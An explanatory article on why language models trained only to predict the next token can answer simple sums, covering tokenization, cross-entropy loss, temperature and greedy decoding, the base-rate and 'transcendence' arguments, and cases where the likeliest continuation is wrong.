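# Why models trained to predict the next token can answer simple arithmetic

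## What a language model is trained to do and how it writes an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train these models on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage continues from its start. A model trained this way writes 12 when given "7 + 5 =", even though no programmer writes a rule for addition into it and nothing in this training checks sums.

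The shortest explanation, the base-rate argument, is that 12 is the most common continuation of "7 + 5 =" in the training text. Whether that is enough depends on what exactly the model predicts and how a prediction becomes a written answer.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate piece of software, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Each token has an ID number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of research on these models, put typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Tokenizers differ from model to model and split the same string in different places. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, counted four to nine tokens in "antidisestablishmentarianism", depending on the tokenizer.

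Most large models use some variant of byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. This works well for words but gives haphazard results for numbers, because a number gets its own token only if it was common enough in that text. In the vocabulary of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a number like 710 can have its own token while 711 has none, and four-digit numbers split in several different ways.

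Later developers set rules for splitting numbers into tokens. Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Meta's Llama split every number into single digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into threes from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Both conventions are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen models as using single digits and the newer Llama models as using groups of up to three. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) suggest that current Claude models also group digits in threes.

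Models differ in how they divide the answer to 7 + 5 into tokens. Token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) imply that 12 is one token in Llama 3 but two, "1" and "2", in Qwen and Google's Gemma. The paper also reports that Llama 3 gives the token "9" the ID 24 and the token "10" the ID 605. These IDs are labels that carry no information about quantity. The network exchanges each ID for an embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Anything in the model that reflects the fact that 10 is one more than 9 was learned in training.

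### The next-token distribution and the loss

The network takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. One run of the network, from input to next-token distribution, is called a forward pass.

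*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I wrote a". A good model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" as the next word and a low one to "waffle". Now suppose a half-trained model, whose tokenizer keeps 12 as one token, is given "7 + 5 =". It assigns 0.60 to 12, 0.20 to 11, 0.10 to 13 and 0.10 to 35, the product of 7 and 5. These figures are invented and leave no probability for the rest of the vocabulary, but they are adequate for the arithmetic below.

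Training needs a measure of how bad such a prediction is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show that for next-token prediction it reduces to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the passage continues with 12, the imaginary model's loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the passage mistakenly continues with 11, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 in either case. When the passage continues with 12, a model that gave 12 a probability of 0.90 would have a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

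The loss over a long text is the average of these terms, one for each token. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and large models have billions of them. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After an update on a line ending in 12, the model would assign 12 a slightly higher probability in the same context. McCoy and colleagues use a sum of this sort, 17 + 34, to illustrate how a model could learn arithmetic from prediction alone.

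Cross-entropy loss treats number tokens as unrelated categories, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out, so when the next token in the text is 12, probability placed on 13 raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability placed on an unrelated word. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Training on a web page that reads "7 + 5 = 11" raises the probability of 11 in the same way that training on a correct page raises the probability of 12. Any preference for correct sums has to come from the text, or from whatever the network learns that helps it predict the text.

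### From a distribution to a written answer

Writing an answer requires a rule for picking a token from the distribution. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With the figures above, a greedy model writes 12 every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model would write 12 six times in ten and something wrong the other four.

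Most systems that sample also apply a temperature, *T*, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the form that Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use, each probability goes to the power 1/*T*, and a division by the total makes the results add up to one again:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

Here *p(w)* is the model's original probability for the token *w*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same operation as dividing the scores by *T* before the softmax. At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared. 0.60 becomes 0.36, and the others become 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing these squares by their total of 0.42 gives the first column of figures below.

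| Token after "7 + 5 =" | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 35 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

As *T* falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperature affects how often the model writes lower-ranked tokens, but doesn't change the tokens' ranking by probability.

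"The model answers 12" can therefore describe very different probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives 12 a probability of 0.30 and 11 a probability of 0.29 scores as well on this sum as one that gives 12 a probability of 0.99. With sampling at *T* = 1, the first model would be wrong seven times in ten. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text in essays and conversation, where people prefer some randomness. Randomness has little benefit for sums, and Singh and Strouse, for instance, ran all their addition experiments with greedy decoding.

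A model runs one forward pass for each token of its answer. After each pass, the system adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A model that splits numbers into digits answers "7 + 5 =" with one pass that produces "1" and a second, on "7 + 5 = 1", that produces "2". A third pass must then produce something other than a digit, or the number would continue, for example as 120 or 125. The sum of 8302080 and 3529456 is 11831536, which takes eight passes to write digit by digit but only three in chunks of up to three digits (118, 315, 36). Either way, the model writes the leftmost digits first, whereas children learn to add on paper starting from the right.

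The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.90 and then "2" a probability of 0.95, it gives "12" a probability of 0.855. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, does not always produce the most probable answer. In a toy example from Karan and Du, the most probable two-letter string is *ab*, with a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with *b* instead, because two strings begin with *b* and their probabilities of 0.25 each add up to more than 0.40.

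During training, the context always comes from the real text, even where the model's own prediction was wrong. Textbooks call this teacher forcing. When the model writes an answer, its own tokens become the context, so a wrong first digit stays there and affects the prediction of every later token.

Engineers have found ways around the rule of one pass per token. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single pass, without changing the output distribution. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks that they don't have to fill in from left to right. The discussion here covers ordinary language models, which write from left to right.

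### Base models, prompts and later training

The training described so far is pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has had no other training. It continues text and is not yet a chatbot. Given "7 + 5 =", a base model may write 12, but it may also write a question mark or a row of underscores, since worksheets contain those too. Neither would count as a mistake under the loss.

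The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which places solved examples before the question: "3 + 4 = 7, 6 + 2 = 8, 7 + 5 =". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made the method standard. Brown and colleagues typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, and called the setting with an instruction and no examples zero-shot. The examples don't change the model's weights. They are part of the context and affect the answer only through the forward pass. They seem mostly to indicate the task and the format. Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can improve a model's performance, which would be odd if the model were learning the task from them. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one it met in training. For single-digit addition,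 recognition is much more plausible, because two solved sums are hardly enough to teach addition.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss. They then reward it for preferred outputs or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a program can verify. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues could set these later phases aside because pretraining was so dominant. That is harder to justify now, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. The puzzle about 7 + 5 is clearest for base models, because a current chatbot has been trained to do much more than continue text, and that extra training may partly explain its success at arithmetic.

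Post-trained models also differ in how they arrive at an answer. When a model gives a direct answer, it has only the few forward passes that lead up to the answer's tokens. When it uses written working, also called chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps first. Each token of those steps adds a forward pass, and the intermediate results stay in the text for later passes to use. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that DeepSeek v3.1 wrote an average of 13 tokens per addition problem with reasoning switched off and 5,515 with reasoning at the maximum.

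Working counts only if it comes before the answer. The safety report prints two replies to a riddle whose solution is a coffee bean. One opens with "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line. The other goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before giving an answer. The first reply is a direct answer by the definition above, because its explanation came after the answer and so could not have helped to produce it.

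Three questions remain about the answer 12. The first is why training favours the correct answer, when the loss does not measure whether a sum is correct and the training text contains mistakes. The second is how a forward pass turns the tokens of "7 + 5 =" into a probability distribution in which 12 is the most likely answer. The third is how far the ability extends to sums that were not in the training text, to longer numbers and to multiplication.

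## The argument that the likeliest continuation is the correct one

The base-rate argument explains why training favours the correct answer even though the loss does not measure correctness. It has three premises:

1. In the training text, the correct answer follows a simple sum more often than any particular wrong answer does.
2. Training moves the model's next-token distribution towards the distribution of continuations in that text.
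3. Greedy decoding writes the mode of the model's distribution, meaning its single most probable outcome.

If all three are true, a model using greedy decoding writes the correct answer, whether or not it performs addition internally. The correct answer only has to appear in the training text more often than any single wrong answer, even if the wrong answers are more common in total.

An early, informal version of the argument appears in *Implications of GPT-2*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. GPT-2, then a new model, had been trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). One commenter was fairly sure that GPT-2 could not complete "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". The commenter later became less confident because, for any two small numbers such as 2 and 3, the training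 text plausibly contains "2,3" more often than "3,2". A model that had learned only this pattern would put many short lists in the right order and so would seem to sort. The commenter therefore proposed testing GPT-2 on finding the median of five random digits, such as [9,2,1,6,8]. The frequency of neighbouring numbers is little help in that task, and the commenter expected GPT-2 to fail at least one time in five.

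### Why training moves the model towards the text

Take every place in the training text where "7 + 5 =" occurs. Let *q(w)* be the share of those places where the next token is *w*, and let *p(w)* be the probability that the model gives to *w*. The model's average loss over these places is the cross-entropy of the two distributions:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_w q(w)\,\ln p(w)$$

Adding and subtracting the sum of *q(w)* ln *q(w)* splits this into two parts:

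$$H(q,p) = \underbrace{-\sum_w q(w)\,\ln q(w)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_w q(w)\,\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how varied the continuations are. It depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. This follows from the inequality ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, which is an equality only at *x* = 1. Setting *x* = *p(w)*/*q(w)* and averaging over the text's distribution shows that minus the KL divergence is at most the sum of *p(w)* − *q(w)* over the tokens that occur in the text. That sum can't exceed zero, because the *q(w)* add up to one and the *p(w)* add up to one or less. The lowest possible average loss is therefore the entropy of the text, and only a model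 that reproduces the text's distribution reaches it.

With a softmax, the slope of the average loss with respect to the score of a token *w* is *p(w)* − *q(w)*. If gradient descent could adjust the scores directly, it would raise the score of every token whose probability was below its share in the text and lower the score of every token whose probability was above it, until each probability matched the token's share.

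Suppose that a sum occurs many times in the text, with the right answer 40% of the time and each of 30 wrong answers 2% of the time. Every answer is a single token. The entropy of this text is about 2.71. The figures below are for four models. Each gives the correct answer a different probability and divides the rest evenly among the 30 wrong ones.

| Probability of the correct answer | Average loss | KL divergence |
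|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (all 31 answers equal) | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 3.46 | 0.75 |

The model with the lowest loss is as unreliable as the text. The model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 has a slightly higher loss than one that guesses evenly among all 31 answers, and further training on this text would lower that 0.90. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss.

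### How closely real models match their text

Real models only approximate this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining as density estimation, which means recovering a probability distribution from samples. The optimal base model would match the training distribution exactly, but they note that it would need a prohibitively large amount of data. The context for a sum on a web page also includes all the text before it, and that longer context may occur only once. The network therefore has to pool what it learns from similar contexts, and its scores for different contexts depend on the same weights.

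Some indirect evidence suggests that base models come reasonably close. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and recorded the share that gave the most common answer. They call a model calibrated if, among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on questions that included trivia and grade-school mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

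Nakkiran and colleagues give an explanation close to the argument above. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate. It could lower its loss by taking some probability away from its favoured answers, and pretraining would probably make such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and support this assumption with experiments and some partial theoretical results.

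However, calibration is a weaker property than matching the text. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that assigns equal probability to every possible string is perfectly calibrated by their measure. The experiments also compared the models' confidence with the correct answers to test questions, and nobody counted how often each answer occurred in the training text.

The premise about training is also specific to base models. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained further on example responses were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on people's preferences between responses. Preference training does not minimise cross-entropy, so the decomposition cannot be used to predict its effects.

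Matching the training data can even be harmful if each question occurs only once. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition modulo 113, in which a sum that reaches 113 starts again from zero. They used half of all possible pairs of numbers and replaced up to 80% of the answers with random wrong ones. Each pair came with a single answer, so a network could match the data perfectly only by memorising the errors. The larger networks did this, which badly distorted their output on new pairs, but their weights still contained the correct rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest periodic pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new pairs was nearly perfect, even with 80% of the training answers wrong. Networks too small to memorise everything often gave the correct answer even for pairs that came with a wrong one. The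 errors in a text cancel out only if the model combines many examples, either repetitions of one sum or different sums that follow the same rule.

### When most of the text is wrong

If a model exactly matches the earlier text that is right 40% of the time, the correct answer is 20 times as probable as any one wrong answer. Sampling at temperature *T* raises this ratio to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.5 the ratio becomes 400, and since there are 30 wrong answers, the model is right with probability 400/(400 + 30), or about 93%.

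| Decoding | Probability that the model writes the correct answer |
|---|---|
| T = 2 | 13% |
| T = 1 | 40% |
| T = 0.7 | 71% |
| T = 0.5 | 93% |
| Greedy | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. Under greedy decoding it always gets this sum right, even though three fifths of the training examples for the sum were wrong. This result depends on the errors being spread across different answers. If all the wrong examples gave the same answer, greedy decoding would produce that answer every time.

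*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument. It calls any source of training answers an "expert", however unreliable, and uses "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms its best expert. If the experts contribute equally to every question, a model that minimises the cross-entropy loss reproduces the average of their answer distributions. Sampling from it at temperature 1 gives the experts' average score, which can't exceed the best expert's. In this setting, transcendence requires a lower temperature.

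Their simplest case has one noisy expert. With probability ρ this expert picks one of the possible answers at random, and otherwise gives a correct one. For a sum with one correct answer and *N* possible answers, the expert's distribution is:

$$f_\rho(\text{correct}) = (1-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{N}, \qquad f_\rho(\text{each wrong answer}) = \frac{\rho}{N}$$

The correct answer also gets a share of the random picks, so it leads every wrong answer by exactly 1 − ρ. This lead is positive for any ρ below 1, so a low enough temperature recovers the correct answer. The example with 40% and 2% corresponds to this expert with *N* = 31 and ρ = 0.62.

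The proof covers even an expert who guesses 99% of the time. With 31 possible answers, such an expert gives the correct answer about 4.2% of the time and each wrong answer about 3.2%. Greedy decoding from a perfect copy of this distribution would always be right, while sampling would need a temperature of about 0.05 to be right nine times in ten. To get such a copy, Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. But in a text with only 100 of this expert's answers, the correct one would appear about four times, and at least one of the 30 wrong answers would probably appear more often by chance. With 10,000 answers, the correct one would almost certainly be the most common. How often a sum occurs therefore matters more when the text is less reliable.

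When a model is trained on several experts, sampling at low temperature acts like a vote among them. Suppose one writer answers "7 + 5 =" correctly 45% of the time and writes 11 otherwise, while a second is also correct 45% of the time but otherwise writes 13. Both are wrong more often than right, but their average gives 12 a probability of 0.45 and each error 0.275, so a greedy model trained on both always writes 12. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for specialists, who are each right on their own share of the questions and guess on the rest. For example, if one person knows the seven times table and another knows the eight times table, a model trained on both can do better than either.

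### Chess players and invented facts

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict how the text continued, with no picture of the board, list of the rules or information about the players' ratings. The researchers trained each model only on games between players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then rated the models on the same scale by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

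At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The 1000 model thus played some 500 points above anyone in its training data. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed its ceiling. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that agreed with Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its winning chances rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions, presumably those where a weak player might blunder.

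Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest model failed to improve on its data because those data were less varied. They measured how much players' moves differed in common positions, and found the least variation in the games with the highest rating ceiling. They interpret this to mean that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player with errors added. Stronger players may share gaps in their knowledge, which a vote can't remove. With only three models to compare, this remains a plausible interpretation. They also say that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

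Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, that low temperature helps "as long as expert errors are uncorrelated". They tested this with facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before. Each simulated expert knew a fixed fraction of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest, drawn at random from entities of the right type. They trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The number of experts mattered because their false beliefs were independent, so about 20 of the 100 agreed on the truth about any fact, while the other 80 or so were scattered across wrong answers.

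Research on addition provides similar evidence. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learned from correct sums of up to ten digits and then from their own answers to longer ones. A majority vote among several independently trained models made those answers more reliable. The models also kept improving after memorising some of their mistakes, provided wrong examples did not dominate the training data.

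Text can also be better than its average author because people write more often about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection" and distinguish it from the vote, which they call "skill denoising". Selection probably favours arithmetic, because textbooks, worked solutions and tables contain many sums and most of their authors can add. It is therefore plausible that the correct answer to an easy sum has a large majority in the text, although the argument needs only a narrow lead.

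### From the likeliest token to the likeliest answer

The size of that majority matters because greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer when that answer has more than one token, as in the earlier two-letter example.

A model that writes one digit at a time can get 198 + 205 = 403 wrong under greedy decoding even if it has matched the text perfectly. With the earlier figures, the correct answer has a probability of 40% and each of 30 wrong answers has 2%. If 28 of the wrong answers begin with 3, as they might if people lose a carry, and the other two are 402 and 413, the probability that the answer begins with 3 is 28 × 0.02 = 0.56, and the probability that it begins with 4 is only 0.44. Greedy decoding therefore always writes 3, after which no continuation can be correct, even though 403 is 20 times as probable as any other answer.

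Low temperature has the same defect, because it sharpens each step separately. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of starting with 4 falls from 0.44 to 0.38, and the model writes 403 about 38% of the time, slightly less often than at *T* = 1. Applying the same exponent to whole answers would give 93%, as in the single-token case. Karan and Du explain that sharpening each token favours tokens with many unlikely continuations, whereas sharpening whole sequences favours tokens with a few very likely ones. Their method repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onwards, and the probability of the whole sequence helps decide whether each new version is accepted. On mathematics, programming and science questions, base models using this method scored close to models trained with reinforcement learning.

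A simpler remedy is to sample many complete answers and take the most common. In the example, 50 samples at temperature 1 would contain 403 about 20 times and each wrong answer about once. Nakkiran and colleagues found something similar when they let base models write out their working on grade-school problems. The most common of the 50 final answers was almost always right, even though its share of the samples was well below 100%. The variation in these answers came from the models' own working, not from wrong answers in the text.

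Greedy decoding produces the correct answer if the model gives that answer as a whole a probability above one half. Each correct token, given the correct tokens before it, is at least as probable as the whole answer, so no other token can be more probable at any step. For 7 + 5, the correct answer very probably has such a majority, so splitting 12 into two digits makes no difference. For a sum that people often get wrong, the outcome may depend on the tokenizer. A model that stores 403 as one token would answer correctly where the digit-by-digit model fails.

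In reply to the test with medians, a participant in the *Implications of GPT-2* thread observed that software could turn any probability above 50% into certainty, so that a model with a moderate preference for the right answer would always write it. The same rule would make a list endless if another comma were more likely than not after every number. With a 60% chance of continuing each time, a list has only about a 0.6% probability of running for ten more numbers, but a model that always takes the likelier option would never stop.

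### What the text has to contain

This argument assumes that the sum, or something sufficiently like it, occurs in the training text. Abreu and colleagues state this assumption for both denoising and selection, requiring that any test question have some chance of appearing in the training data. They treat unseen questions as a separate category, "skill generalization", where a model has to combine pieces of knowledge and there are no earlier answers to count. The chess models partly fit this category. Most games are unique after about 15 moves, so the models could not have relied on counting votes on identical positions and must have treated similar positions alike.

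The base-rate argument treats 7 + 5 = 12 as an isolated fact, like a stranger's birthday. Nobody can work out a birthday from other people's birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text occur only once, a base model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. In arithmetic a rule connects the cases, and an earlier analysis, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on systematic facts of this kind. The base-rate argument doesn't use the rule, so it covers only sums that people have written down often enough for the correct answer to be the most common one. Longer sums quickly fall outside that range. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched one model family's public post-training data, but not the much larger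 pretraining text, and found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums, one of 98 four-digit sums and none with six digits.

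## When the likeliest continuation is wrong

The first premise of the base-rate argument, that the correct answer outnumbers every single wrong one, fails if one mistake is popular enough.

Suppose writers solve a problem correctly 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, but 45% of the time they give the same wrong answer. Another 15 wrong answers appear 1% of the time each. A model that matches this text gives the shared wrong answer a probability of 0.45, so greedy decoding always picks it, even though the text is as accurate as before.

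| Decoding | Correct answer | Shared mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| T = 0.5 | 44% | 56% | under 1% |
| T = 0.2 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| T = 0.1 | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| T = 0.05 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature helps a little at first, because it removes the rare mistakes. Lowering it further only widens the gap between the shared mistake and the correct answer. The shared mistake is 1.125 times as probable as the correct answer at *T* = 1, about 3.2 times at *T* = 0.1 and 10.5 times at *T* = 0.05. Voting also fails because the shared mistake is more probable. The most common of 50 answers sampled at *T* = 1 is correct about a third of the time, and the most common of 1,000 only about 4% of the time.

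Recent models make some errors that a majority vote doesn't correct. For *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, where some familiar words had special meanings, and withheld the definitions. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. They drew ten more answers to each question at temperature 1. On 93 of the 229, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, and a majority vote corrected only 38% of the original errors. Different models also often missed the same questions. DeepSeek missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent.

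### The bat and the ball

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models on 150 problems of this and two similar kinds. They wrote new problems because the original puzzles and their solutions were probably in the training text. Several hundred people, each given a few of the problems, were right 38% of the time and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. One of the best GPT-3 models, at temperature 0, was right 5% of the time and gave the tempting answer 80% of the time. The smallest models' answers were mostly irrelevant or wrong in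 some other way.

The human results follow the same pattern as the invented example. If the training text contained answers in those proportions, a model that reproduced them and always chose the most likely answer would always be wrong. But printed versions of the puzzle usually include the solution, and nobody had written a wrong answer to the new problem about a potato and a camera. It seems more likely that GPT-3 had learned to subtract one amount from the other, a shortcut that works in many other word problems. Under either explanation, the model's most likely continuation was wrong.

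Later models made this mistake less often. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 got 59% of the problems right and gave the tempting answer on 15%, while GPT-4 got 96% right and never gave the tempting answer. Most of these replies included written working, but that explains only part of the improvement, because GPT-4 was still right 88% of the time when Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer. The older GPT-3 model went from 0% to about 78% correct on bat-and-ball problems when the prompt began with 30 solved ones. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so the network could evidently compute the right answer when the context made that answer likely.

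Familiar wording still misled stronger models in early 2025. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one condition in each of a set of elementary problems. They excluded changes that only replaced the numbers, because models handled those well. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the modified version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the modified problems, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. Telling the models to take each problem literally raised o1's score only to 41%.

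### Popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14812 instead of 152643. People don't commonly give 14812 as the answer, so the model made this error because it had not learned the patterns in its training text well enough. A model that fits the text better should make fewer errors of this kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

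Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Under greedy decoding, the best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The 58% doesn't show how truthful the model is on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues chose over half of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right.

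The trend with size has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 update by the benchmark's creators, judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Larger base models also now seemed to do better than smaller ones. An earlier critique, *Gaming TruthfulQA*, had shown that simple rules could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The update therefore introduced a version with two carefully matched options, and models scored about the same on the old and new versions.

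### Predicting the writer

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the ruling party can require people to believe that two plus two makes five. In an essay about the novel, 5 may be the best prediction after "2 + 2 =", and a model that predicted 4 would have a higher loss there. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Inverse Scaling* that a low loss requires a model to predict faulty reasoning and misinformation as well as sound arguments.

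What a model learns to predict is therefore what the writer of this particular text will put next. If *i* stands for a kind of writer, then

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})=\sum_i P(i\mid\text{context})\;P(\text{answer}\mid i,\text{context})$$

Abreu and colleagues define their mixture of experts in the same way. The first factor is the probability that this kind of writer produced the text so far, and the second is the probability that such a writer would give this answer. Text that only a careless writer would produce raises the first factor for careless writers, which makes their mistakes more likely.

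Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 writers are ordinary. They get a sum right 98% of the time and give each of 20 wrong answers 0.1% of the time. The remaining writer usually adds one to the correct answer, as a joke or as part of a puzzle, but gives the correct answer 10% of the time. The table shows the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the answers after "3 + 3 =".

| Sums earlier in the text | Probability of an add-one writer | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 |
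|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 1 + 1 = 3 | 47% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Two wrong sums are enough to make 7 the best prediction, even though add-one writers are very rare.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) reports this test on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using numbers up to 999. All six learned to add one, and did so more reliably with more examples. Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The expected answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

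The formula describes an ideal predictor and doesn't imply that a network contains a list of writers. In Google's Gemma 2, Ye and colleagues found six small components that carried the instruction to add one. When they replaced these components' outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the correct sum every time. Apparently it had been computing the correct sum and then adding one.

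A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the usual answer when the context should change it. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task, Redefine, has 1,244 questions. In one example, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and the model chooses between 4, which follows the instruction, and the usual 3. In every model family they tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families it did no better than chance. In another task, a model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

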